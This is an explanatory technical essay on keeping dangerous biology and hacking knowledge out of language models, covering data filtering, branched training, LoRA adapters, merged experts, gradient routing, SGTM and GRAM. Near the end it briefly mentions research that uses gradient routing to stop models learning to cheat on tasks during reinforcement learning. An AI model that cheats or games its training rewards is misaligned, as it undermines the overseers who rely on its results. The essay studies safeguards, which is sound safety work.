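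It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing while the program's usual defences are on. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the data removal solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

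The test appears to be small, since solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 of 21 tasks would give exactly these four percentages. (A multiple of 21, such as 42, would also fit.) If there were 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference small enough to be chance.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore started from K3's existing weights and did not pretrain a new base model, though it may have repeated some mid-training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber data from the reinforcement-learning environments and the "training corpus", a term that could be taken to include pretraining data. Because both versions share K3's pretraining, both could draw on whatever K3 had learned about hacking at that stage. The comparison measures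 the effect of removing security data late in training, and a model that had never trained on such data might have scored much lower.

In a statement quoted by AsiaOne, Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would push the absolute frontier of cyber capability forward. A model can meet that standard and still be very good at hacking, as long as some closed model is better. The predecessor, K3, met it comfortably. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 performed well below the most capable recent models when British and American government testers asked it to develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

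### Ordinary expertise in dangerous work

Wei's account is an instance of a more general argument that most of the skills needed to carry out a biological or computer attack are also needed for legitimate work. Growing a pathogen and developing a vaccine both require keeping cultures alive and working out why an experiment failed. Writing an exploit and fixing the bug both require reading unfamiliar code and understanding how a program uses memory. Most text that teaches these skills never mentions an attack, so a narrow filter leaves it in the training data, and a filter broad enough to remove it also removes the legitimate expertise.

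The argument is strongest if the ordinary skills are enough, or if the model can easily work out or look up the rest. But even if 95% of the knowledge involved is ordinary, the other 5% could be indispensable. Anthropic's system card describes the processes behind biological weapons as prone to failure and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. In its planning trial, every participant made critical errors, including those who had Opus 4. A narrow filter could be very effective if the knowledge needed to get past a bottleneck appears mainly in a small, recognisable set of documents, but it would do little if getting past the bottleneck takes general laboratory skill.

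The evidence on biology depends on what the test measures. The WMDP-Bio results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised facts are separable, at least in small models. The Opus 4 results suggest that the danger doesn't come only from facts, since the model helped more with planning than Sonnet 3.7 did but scored no higher on weapons knowledge. Entanglement also predicts the smaller loss of biology under medical filters.

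For hacking, the Kimi results favour the entanglement argument more strongly. The exploit score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security data, and by 47.7 points, about five sixths as much, to the version trained without it. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the security data that Moonshot found and removed. General training in coding and long tasks is the most likely cause, although some security material may have slipped through. The test also favours general skill over recall, because it gives the model the source code and a hint. K3 plausibly already had much of the relevant knowledge, and further training made it better at using it. If so, late filtering would be a weak safeguard against hacking, but the results don't show what a pretraining filter could do.

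Wei's objection to broad filters is strongest when every user has the same model. O'Brien suggested giving the filtered model to the general public, for whom college-level biology may be enough, and training a second version on the withheld data for registered specialists.

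## Training one filtered base model and adding the withheld knowledge afterwards

O'Brien's suggestion is a form of branching, the simplest way to share the cost of training between several models. The developer trains one base model on core data alone, copies it, and continues training each copy on a withheld domain. O'Brien would make the copies after mid-training. The public copy, which he expects to serve more than 99% of users, would go straight to ordinary post-training, while the specialists' copy would be trained on the withheld text before post-training.

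Branching saves so much computation because the developer processes the core data only once and the withheld domains are small. In Roland and colleagues' data, each domain has 40 million tokens. If each of four branches mixes its domain's tokens with an equal amount of core text, the branches add 320 million tokens, or 2% of the core data. A profile with two or more domains needs its own branch trained on all of them, so covering all 16 profiles takes 15 branches. Together, those would add only about 2.6 billion tokens, or 16% of the core data.

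### Why the branches need core data too

A copy trained only on virology papers would get better at virology and worse at much else. Each gradient update shifts weights that other subjects also depend on, and nothing in the virology papers corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, called rehearsal or replay, is to mix some of the original kind of text into the later training. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) compared training on a mixture of mathematical and general text with training on mathematical text alone. The model trained on the mixture scored 0.57% lower on mathematics and 11.99% higher on general tests, although it also received more training.

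A modest amount of rehearsal is often enough to preserve general abilities. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that 5–15% of earlier data does so consistently, though the best share depends on the task and the model. In *EvoLM* (2025), 8 billion tokens of earlier text worked better than either 1.6 billion or 16 billion in a later training run of about 50 billion.

Rehearsal can also help the model learn the new domain. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the best mixture was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Code, the subject explicitly excluded from the general text, benefited least and tolerated less replay. A withheld domain is also excluded from the general text, so rehearsal may do little beyond protecting general knowledge.

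Roland and colleagues control rehearsal with the core-to-auxiliary ratio, the number of core batches for each batch of domain text in a branch. They tested it on Simple Stories, two million synthetic children's stories in 48 topics, four of which served as auxiliary domains. Each branch was an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model with 26 million weights. Raising the ratio lifted core performance from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered retain performance from 1.06 to 0.90. At the low end of the range, a branch predicted stories on its own topic better than the unfiltered baseline did, but was clearly worse on the core stories. Forget performance stayed between about 0.69 and 0.74, which makes sense because a branch never trains on the other withheld topics, whatever the ratio.

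The researchers attribute the fall in retain performance to a loss of adapter capacity. But they define the ratio as a mix of data, which doesn't change the size of the adapter. Core text and domain text may be competing for the same few weights.

On real dual-use data they used a ratio of 1 for adapters and 4 for full copies, so core data made up half of the text for adapters and four fifths for full copies. That is far more than the survey's 5–15%, but it adds little training when the domain has only 40 million tokens. They also trained the full copies at a fifth of the original learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Both precautions are reasonable for a full copy, since every weight in it can change.

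Rehearsal doesn't prevent all forgetting, and average scores can hide the forgetting that still happens. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open-weight models on web text from after their original training. Well over half of the pages came from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited, which gave the models a kind of rehearsal. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of where they started. But across 191 comparisons on questions about the news, the models lost roughly 0.6 previously correct answers for each new correct answer they gained. Many of the questions were true-or-false, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

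Another drawback of branching may be that the model sees the domain late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models benefited from seeing a domain early in pretraining, and that no amount of later replay made up for missing it. The benefit was largest for domains that were scarce in the general data. Filtering removes the domain from the base model's pretraining data altogether, so the specialists' model in O'Brien's plan could end up weaker at virology than one trained on it from the start. Roland and colleagues saw little such difference, but they caution that larger domains or repeated passes over the data might produce one.

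### Adapters on a frozen base

A full copy for each domain means storing and running several complete models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights frozen and training a small addition to them. Take one layer of the network, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the output becomes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and the developer chooses a small one. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapter has no effect at first. (In practice a constant also scales the product $BA$.)

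Each MLP block in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model has two large matrices of 1,600 × 6,400 = 10.24 million weights each. A rank-128 adapter for one of these matrices has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 1.024 million weights, a tenth as many. The full adapter for one domain covers both matrices in all 24 layers and has about 49 million weights.

Many adapters can share one base model because $W_0$ is the same for everyone. An anonymous user's request goes through $W_0$ alone, and the vaccine laboratory's request goes through $W_0$ plus the virology adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that modern serving software can keep many adapters in memory and run them in the same batch. Switching an adapter off exactly restores the base model, which never trained on the withheld text. A user cleared for two domains could in principle use the sum of two adapters without further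 training, although Roland and colleagues found that adapters generally performed worse when combined.

### How much an adapter can learn

The product $BA$ can change a layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions. A rank of 128 therefore allows 128 directions, while an unrestricted update to the same matrix could use 1,600. Hu and colleagues expected this limit to matter little because they suspected that adapting a model to a new task requires only a low-rank change. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough on their tasks, even where the full rank was 12,288. But those tasks included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, for which the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. Virology would be largely new to a filtered base model, so the adapter would have to hold much more knowledge.

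*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that low rank can be a real limit. The researchers continued training Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights, and tested the results on 164 programming problems. At rank 256, the highest they tried, LoRA scored 22.4% after 20 billion tokens. Full training scored 21.8% after only 4 billion and later reached 26.3%. The gap was wider in mathematics, where LoRA peaked at 20.3% on a set of school problems and full training reached 29.3%. The changes that full training made to the weights had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA adapters.

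On smaller instruction datasets (about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics), high-rank LoRA matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a wider range of experiments. They explain that an adapter learns as efficiently as full fine-tuning until the data contain more information than its weights can store, and then learns more slowly. They cite an estimate that a network can store about two bits per weight, and they estimate that typical text contains up to about one bit of information per token.

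By these figures, Biderman and colleagues' rank-256 adapter, with about 640 million weights, could store roughly 1.3 billion bits, while 20 billion tokens of code could contain up to 20 billion bits. Roland and colleagues' adapter could store about 98 million bits, and each of their domains had about 40 million tokens, or 40 million bits at one bit per token. A small model needs more than one bit per token for specialist papers, so the second adapter's real margin is smaller. But an adapter can learn a subject without memorising every word. The estimate at least explains why LoRA fell behind in Biderman and colleagues' setting and did well in Roland and colleagues'.

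Roland and colleagues say that their small domains and single pass over the data favour LoRA. In a model with 100 million weights, they also replaced the adapters with small MLPs that had the same number of weights as the adapters, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the low-rank form didn't limit the adapters, but it doesn't test whether they were large enough for a bigger domain.

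Their experiments with larger models don't test this either, because domain text and adapter size grow together. At both 800 million and 5 billion weights, there is less than one domain token per adapter weight. Many current models train on far more text for their size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A domain with the same 0.25% share would have about 37 billion tokens, or more than 60 for each weight in an adapter of the same relative size. Few dangerous subjects are likely to have that much text. A developer could also raise the adapter's rank, but a high enough rank gives up much of the saving over a full copy.

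Öncel and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA at a rank of 128 or more matched full training on 6 billion tokens of web text, far more than the capacity estimate would seem to allow. On questions about news from after its original training, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the added training, 0.525 after training with rank 128, 0.534 with rank 256 and 0.540 with full training. Both LoRA scores were within 0.015 of full training, and repeating the full run changed its score by that much. However, much of the text was probably already familiar to the models, and performance levelled off within the first third of training in the two models they checked, so there may have been less to learn than in 20 billion tokens of code.

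An advantage of low rank is that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, Biderman and colleagues' fully trained model averaged 54.5% on three tests of general reasoning, compared with 61.7% for the rank-256 adapter. After training on mathematics, the two were almost equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain the difference. It also found that LoRA forgot more in some cases with high learning rates. For access control, any forgetting affects only users who have the adapter switched on.

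### Experts trained apart and merged

A developer who needs more capacity than an adapter offers can train a full-sized MLP block for each domain and join these blocks in one mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has several parallel MLP blocks, called experts, in each layer. A small router scores the experts for each token and selects which ones process it.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found that experts trained in isolation diverged too much to merge well. They instead trained each expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, with the attention layers also frozen, so that every expert learned to work with that model. They designed this method for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data.

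Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training. They started from a finished 7-billion-weight model and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, where "safety" meant refusing harmful requests. The method works as follows:

1. For each domain, they build a model with two experts. One, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the original MLP blocks, and the other learns the domain.
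2. During mid-training, only the domain expert changes. Fine-tuning on instructions also changes the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, and reinforcement learning changes all the shared layers, including attention.
3. They put the anchor and the four domain experts into one model and average the shared layers wherever the separate runs have changed them.
4. They freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the instruction data.

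The merged model averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests, up from 31.3 for the original. One model retrained on all the domains together averaged 47.8 without mid-training and 50.5 with it. Rehearsal helped here too. The mathematics expert's model scored 15.7 on chat and 33.6 on mathematics after instruction training on mathematics alone, compared with 40.9 and 41.9 with general instructions mixed in.

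Separate experts save the most compute when a developer adds or upgrades a domain. Suppose training on one domain takes one unit of compute. A developer who retrains a single model has to process every domain again, so adding a tenth takes ten units, and building up from one domain to ten takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. With separate experts, each addition takes about one unit plus a little router training, so all ten domains take about ten units. Upgrading a domain likewise requires training only one expert. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9 and no other category fell by more than half a point. Replacing the base model takes much more compute because every expert then has to be retrained.

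Morrison and colleagues did not test whether separate experts can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Their original model had already trained on some mathematics and code, and they measured what each expert added but did not remove an expert and then try to recover that domain's knowledge. The merging step is also a problem for access control. Training a virology expert with reinforcement learning would change attention layers that the developer then averages into everyone's model, and some of what those layers had learned could remain after the expert was removed.

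A developer could avoid this by building a separate model for each profile, merging only the permitted experts, or by keeping the shared layers frozen throughout. But freezing them made the experts worse in these experiments. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 instead of 46.4 because it couldn't learn the new tokens its task required, and the mathematics expert stopped improving during reinforcement learning.

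## Gradient routing: controlling which weights learn from which text

Branching keeps sensitive text out of training until the base model is complete. Gradient routing instead trains on all the text in a single run and uses each text's label to decide which weights it updates. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed it in *Gradient Routing* (2024) as a way to control where in a network a capability ends up. If virology papers update only one small group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training, which is called ablation. The remaining model should then contain little knowledge of virology.

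### One training step with a mask

An ordinary training step begins with the forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions. Backpropagation then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. The update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask before the update:

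$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(y)\odot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the loss on a text $x$ with label $y$. The mask $m(y)$ has one entry per weight, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry of 1 leaves that weight's update unchanged, and an entry of 0 keeps the weight fixed.

Suppose a model has many shared weights and a small group designated for virology. One shared weight is 0.50, one virology weight is 0.30, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first training sentence is "The museum opens at nine", labelled general. Its mask is 1 everywhere, so both weights change. If their gradients are 0.2 and 0.1, they move to 0.48 and 0.29.

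The next sentence, "The virus binds to a receptor on the cell", is labelled as virology. Backpropagation gives gradients of 0.3 and −0.4, but the mask is 0 for shared weights, so the shared weight stays at 0.48 while the virology weight moves to 0.33.

The mask doesn't affect the forward pass, so the virology sentence still runs through the shared weights, which supply the grammar and the ordinary meaning of "cell". The virology weights only have to correct the shared weights' errors, so a small group of weights may be enough for a whole subject.

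### How knowledge reaches the shared weights anyway

The mask depends on the label, and labels are often wrong or missing. A virology paper that the classifier missed gets the general mask and updates every weight. So does a newspaper article that explains in passing how flu spreads.

Correctly labelled text can also leak, because Cloud and colleagues masked only some of the layers. In their main language-model experiment, they trained an eight-layer model with 28 million weights on children's stories. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed words typical of stories about trees and forests to these added neurons. The last three layers had no mask, so those stories trained them as usual.

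Some updates get through even in a masked layer. An MLP block multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple function $f$ to get the neurons' activations $h = f(W_1x)$, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output $W_2h$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the two matrices have the gradients

$$\nabla_{W_2}\ell=\delta\,h^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_{W_1}\ell=\big[(W_2^\top\delta)\odot f'(W_1x)\big]\,x^\top$$

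Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the gradient of the activations, $W_2^\top\delta$. For a shared neuron, the mask blocks changes to the weights leading into it. But $W_2^\top\delta$ doesn't appear in the gradient for $W_2$, so training on the text still changes the weights leading out of the neuron.

A comment on the blog post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raises the further possibility that gradients passing back through the designated weights will train earlier layers too. For example, virology weights in the fifth layer might predict better if the fourth layer distinguished viruses from bacteria more sharply. Backpropagation would then adjust any unmasked weights in the fourth layer to sharpen that distinction, and the change would remain after the ablation.

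The 2024 method also had the opposite problem, that general knowledge ended up in the designated weights. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers, but by 1.94 on general web text. The model had used the same neurons for general text throughout training, so the researchers had to repair it with a short round of further training.

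### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce both problems. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), designates some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer for the dangerous subject. (An attention block has several heads, which work in parallel.) In their largest model, these were 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 heads in each layer. SGTM then treats three kinds of text differently:

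| Text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | All weights active | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as general | Designated weights set to zero | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

Training sets the designated weights to zero on text labelled as general, so the model learns to work without them, as it will have to after ablation. The unlabelled category is for text that the classifier isn't sure about.

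For text labelled as dangerous, SGTM computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update. This blocks the updates to $W_2$ that the 2024 method allowed. Since SGTM does this in every layer, gradients that pass back through the designated weights can't change shared weights in earlier layers either. SGTM also disrupts training less than masking the activations, which stops part of the gradient from reaching earlier layers and so distorts the updates to the weights that are supposed to learn.

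Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A model trained on filtered data reached the 2024 method's final losses, on both biology and other text, a fifth of the way through its training. They also tried SGTM without the mask on the weights leading out of the neurons and heads. That version kept more general knowledge, but for a given loss on general text it removed less biology than plain filtering did.

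### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues needed text whose true labels they knew so that they could control the labelling errors exactly. They had a language model translate a large set of simple English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million weights on both versions, 1.2 billion tokens in total. The goal was to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish while keeping its knowledge of English.

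The SGTM experiments simulated missing labels by moving a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled category, which already held most of the English. SGTM trained on the moved stories with every weight active. The filtered models used for comparison also trained on them, because a filter can only remove text it has identified.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, and nearly as much as a perfect filter. At every higher error rate tested, it removed more than either filtering or the 2024 method. However, SGTM learned English more slowly. At the 1% error rate, its final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's loss 80% of the way through training.

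In further runs, the researchers also labelled some English stories as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the simulated classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when the classifier caught 40–80% of them. SGTM's English was worse than filtering's across most of the range, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse, partly because filtering discards every English story the classifier flags by mistake.

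Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the shared weights learned from the unlabelled Spanish. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as an SGTM model after ablation. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM run. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.007. A filtered model's leakage is 1 by definition, since it learns from missed text like any other model.

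Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging because larger models might otherwise learn more from the little text that a filter misses. But the larger models also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish, so size may not be the only cause.

The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign far too low a probability to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. In their other experiments, the researchers corrected for this by training one adjustment per vocabulary token before measuring the loss. They didn't do this when measuring leakage, to keep the comparison between sizes simple.

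The test was easy in two ways. Spanish and English share little vocabulary, whereas virology and medicine share a lot. The missing labels were also random, so the unlabelled Spanish stories were like the labelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as the lecture transcripts that O'Brien and colleagues worried about.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

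The second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and labelled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Of the remaining text, they labelled a random 10% as general and left the rest unlabelled. They added no artificial errors to the labels, but an article on medicine or ecology can contain a lot of biology without having biology as its main topic.

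They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the neighbouring subjects most likely to contain biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so they trained on more of the remaining text than it did.

The researchers converted each final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 5% of the training compute. Like Rathi and Radford's slowdown, the penalty comes from a curve through models of different sizes, so it isn't a compute ratio.

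| Method | Biology (higher is better) | Neighbouring subjects (lower is better) | General text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The difference in biology knowledge is larger than it looks. The weakly filtered model knew as much biology as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute, while the SGTM model knew only as much as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest model used for the curve took about 1.8% of the largest one's compute.

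On general text, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one because filtering freed up training steps for it. SGTM did slightly worse, with a penalty of 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The practical gap between SGTM and the weak filter is therefore about 15 percentage points.

SGTM kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but lost far more than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off. They plotted the losses throughout training and found that, at any given loss on neighbouring or general text, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. This shows that SGTM didn't remove more biology simply by producing a weaker model. But a developer has to choose between finished models, and going from the weak filter to SGTM raises the penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment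 from 7% to 38%. Some of that penalty presumably comes from losing the biology in those articles, which the developer wanted to remove, but the average doesn't show how much.

The pattern was similar when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead. The loss on biology articles had also risen broadly across tokens, not only on a few technical terms. All of this evidence concerns how well the models predict text, and they were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities.

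For access control, the model also has to be good at biology while the designated weights are still active, because vetted users get that version. In the main configuration it was not good enough, with a compute penalty on biology of 85% even before ablation. Labelled biology text could change only 64 neurons and one attention head per layer, which was apparently not enough to learn the subject well.

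A looser configuration did better. It had 256 designated neurons per layer, and biology text could also update the layer that converts tokens to numbers and the weights leading out of all the neurons. The penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% after. The vetted users' model improved a great deal, but the public model retained more biology than either filter would have left. Shilov and colleagues were mainly trying to make one safe model and present these results as early findings.

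### Absorption

Unlabelled dangerous text updates every weight, so it is surprising that so little Spanish leaked. Cloud and colleagues had already proposed an explanation, which they call absorption. Labelled text first builds useful features in the designated weights. Those features then help the model predict unlabelled text about the same subject, which leaves little error for the shared weights to correct.

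Suppose an unlabelled sentence about viruses continues with the word "receptor". The shared weights alone would give this word a probability of 0.1, but adding the virology weights raises it to 0.8. The training signal at the word's score is the probability minus 1, so the virology weights shrink it from −0.9 to −0.2, and the shared weights change much less than they otherwise would. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* adds the condition that the designated weights must have enough room for the subject, or other weights will have to learn some of it.

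Several results fit this explanation. In a separate experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the signal that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. The virology model showed a similar effect. After the repair and brief retraining on two biology papers, its loss on other biology papers was still 0.182 higher than before ablation, compared with 0.032 on general text. The increase on biology was still 0.171 when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens.

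The children's stories provide a more specific test. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design in which one expert processes the labelled stories about trees and another processes everything else. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but deleting the DEMix expert removed none. Absorption predicts this difference, because DEMix's tree expert is inactive while the model trains on unlabelled stories and so can't reduce the error on them. But the two methods differ in other ways, such as DEMix's other expert training on far more text.

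Shilov and colleagues looked for evidence of absorption in the gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, ran Spanish and English test stories through it without masks, and measured the gradient for each group of weights relative to the size of those weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the designated weights than in the shared ones, and English stories produced the reverse pattern.

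This supports absorption but doesn't establish it. The shared weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. They also measured a model that had finished training with every Spanish story labelled, so the result doesn't show how the separation develops when labels are missing from the start.

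Alternatively, the shared weights may have learned a fair amount of Spanish, but in a form that works only with the deleted weights. The loss after ablation would be high in that case too. This is less likely for the Wikipedia model, given its resistance to fine-tuning, but Shilov and colleagues don't report the same test for the bilingual model.

Later work has left the question open. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used SGTM on the same Wikipedia data and varied the share of training steps that applied it, which produced models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. This supports the claim that the masks separate knowledge, but doesn't explain what happens to unlabelled text. With half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues' method had a forget performance of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They attribute this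 result to absorption but have not investigated the mechanism directly.

The most sceptical evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used gradient routing in fine-tuning to keep models from learning to cheat on tasks. The paper separates two effects that Cloud and colleagues' account combines. The designated weights may reduce the error, which shrinks the updates to all weights, or they may take a larger share of each update. Ward and colleagues call only the second effect "absorption" and describe their evidence for it as weak. In exploratory experiments, they did not find the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

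Both effects require that what the designated weights learn from labelled text also helps with the text the classifier missed. Ward and colleagues point out that their method fails otherwise. If a developer's classifier recognises virology papers but misses laboratory protocols, the shared weights could therefore learn most of the protocols' content, even with a high overall detection rate.

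## GRAM: one model with a removable module for each domain

Selective Gradient Masking set aside weights for one dangerous subject. A developer with four auxiliary domains and 16 profiles needs one model with several removable parts, each of which works whether or not the others are present. In July 2026, researchers at the technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method designed for this, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM is the main subject of the paper by Roland and colleagues, which is also the source of the compute ratio. Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models when the paper was published.

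### A wide core and four narrow modules

GRAM starts from an ordinary Transformer with random weights. In every layer, the developer keeps the usual MLP block, called the core MLP, and adds a much smaller MLP beside it for each auxiliary domain. A domain's module consists of its small MLPs from all the layers. In the 800-million-weight model, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons in each layer and each module has 640, so a module has as many weights as an adapter in the branching experiments.

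All the MLPs in a layer receive the same input, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core MLP and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the small ones, so $N$ is 5 with four domains. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core's switch, $m_1$, is always 1.

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a core of 6,400 neurons plus a virology module of 640 computes the same thing as a single block of 7,040. Roland and colleagues describe the modules as "just additional neurons". The separation comes from how the model is trained. Building the modules as low-rank adapters of the same size instead made almost no difference.

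The formula resembles that of a mixture-of-experts layer, and an earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called the method "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". In a mixture-of-experts model such as the one in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), though, a learned router sets the switches, picking a handful of experts for each input from a pool of up to thousands. Developers usually have to add load balancing so that the model uses all its experts, but nothing ties an expert to one subject. Knowledge of viruses may therefore end up in many experts that also handle other subjects. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that learned routers don't reliably separate domains.

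GRAM sets its switches by the label on the text during training and by the user's profile afterwards, without a router. If an anonymous user asks about viruses, the question runs through the core alone, even though the virology module would predict the answer better. A learned router would tend to send that question to the virology expert.

### DEMix and the need for a shared core

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) had already used labels to choose experts. It replaced every MLP block with eight experts, each as large as the original block and assigned to one source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or product reviews. During training, a document's source determined which expert processed it, and the other seven stayed off. All eight domains shared the attention and embedding layers.

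Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether removing an expert removes what the model learned about its domain. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where higher values mean worse predictions. A small DEMix model averaged 18.2 across the eight domains with all experts available and 28.5 without the relevant expert. Models retrained without the domain averaged 30.6, so removing the expert raised perplexity by about five sixths as much as never training on the domain. In six of the eight domains, the model with the missing expert predicted better than the retrained one. The researchers caution that removing an expert can't guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared layers have trained on every domain.

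The original DEMix experiments gave each expert the same amount of training, on the assumption that every domain had enough text for this. They did not cover rare domains, which were left to future work, but dangerous subjects are usually rare. DEMix did badly when Roland and colleagues tested it on Simple Stories, a set of children's stories in 48 topics. Its core performance was 0.25 and its retain performance 0.18, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for GRAM.

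They attribute this to DEMix experts running without a core. The expert for stories about aliens has to learn how sentences and plots work from the alien stories alone, roughly a fiftieth of the data. A GRAM module for the same topic adds its output to that of a core that has learned this from the other stories, so the module only has to supply what is specific to aliens.

This explains the low retain score, but the core score is harder to explain, because the core expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. The way the researchers evaluated the profiles may be partly responsible. Their version of DEMix runs one expert at a time, and their sample text for a profile that keeps a topic comes from that topic's expert alone. If the core stories went through the same expert, four of the five profiles would have scored badly on them and lowered the average. Gururangan and colleagues partly addressed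 this problem by running several experts together and weighting each by the estimated probability that the text belongs to its domain. Doing the same here might have raised the core score, but the small experts would still have had to learn ordinary English from very little text.

### Four training batches

In GRAM, each batch of training text comes from one dataset, and three settings control what happens to it.

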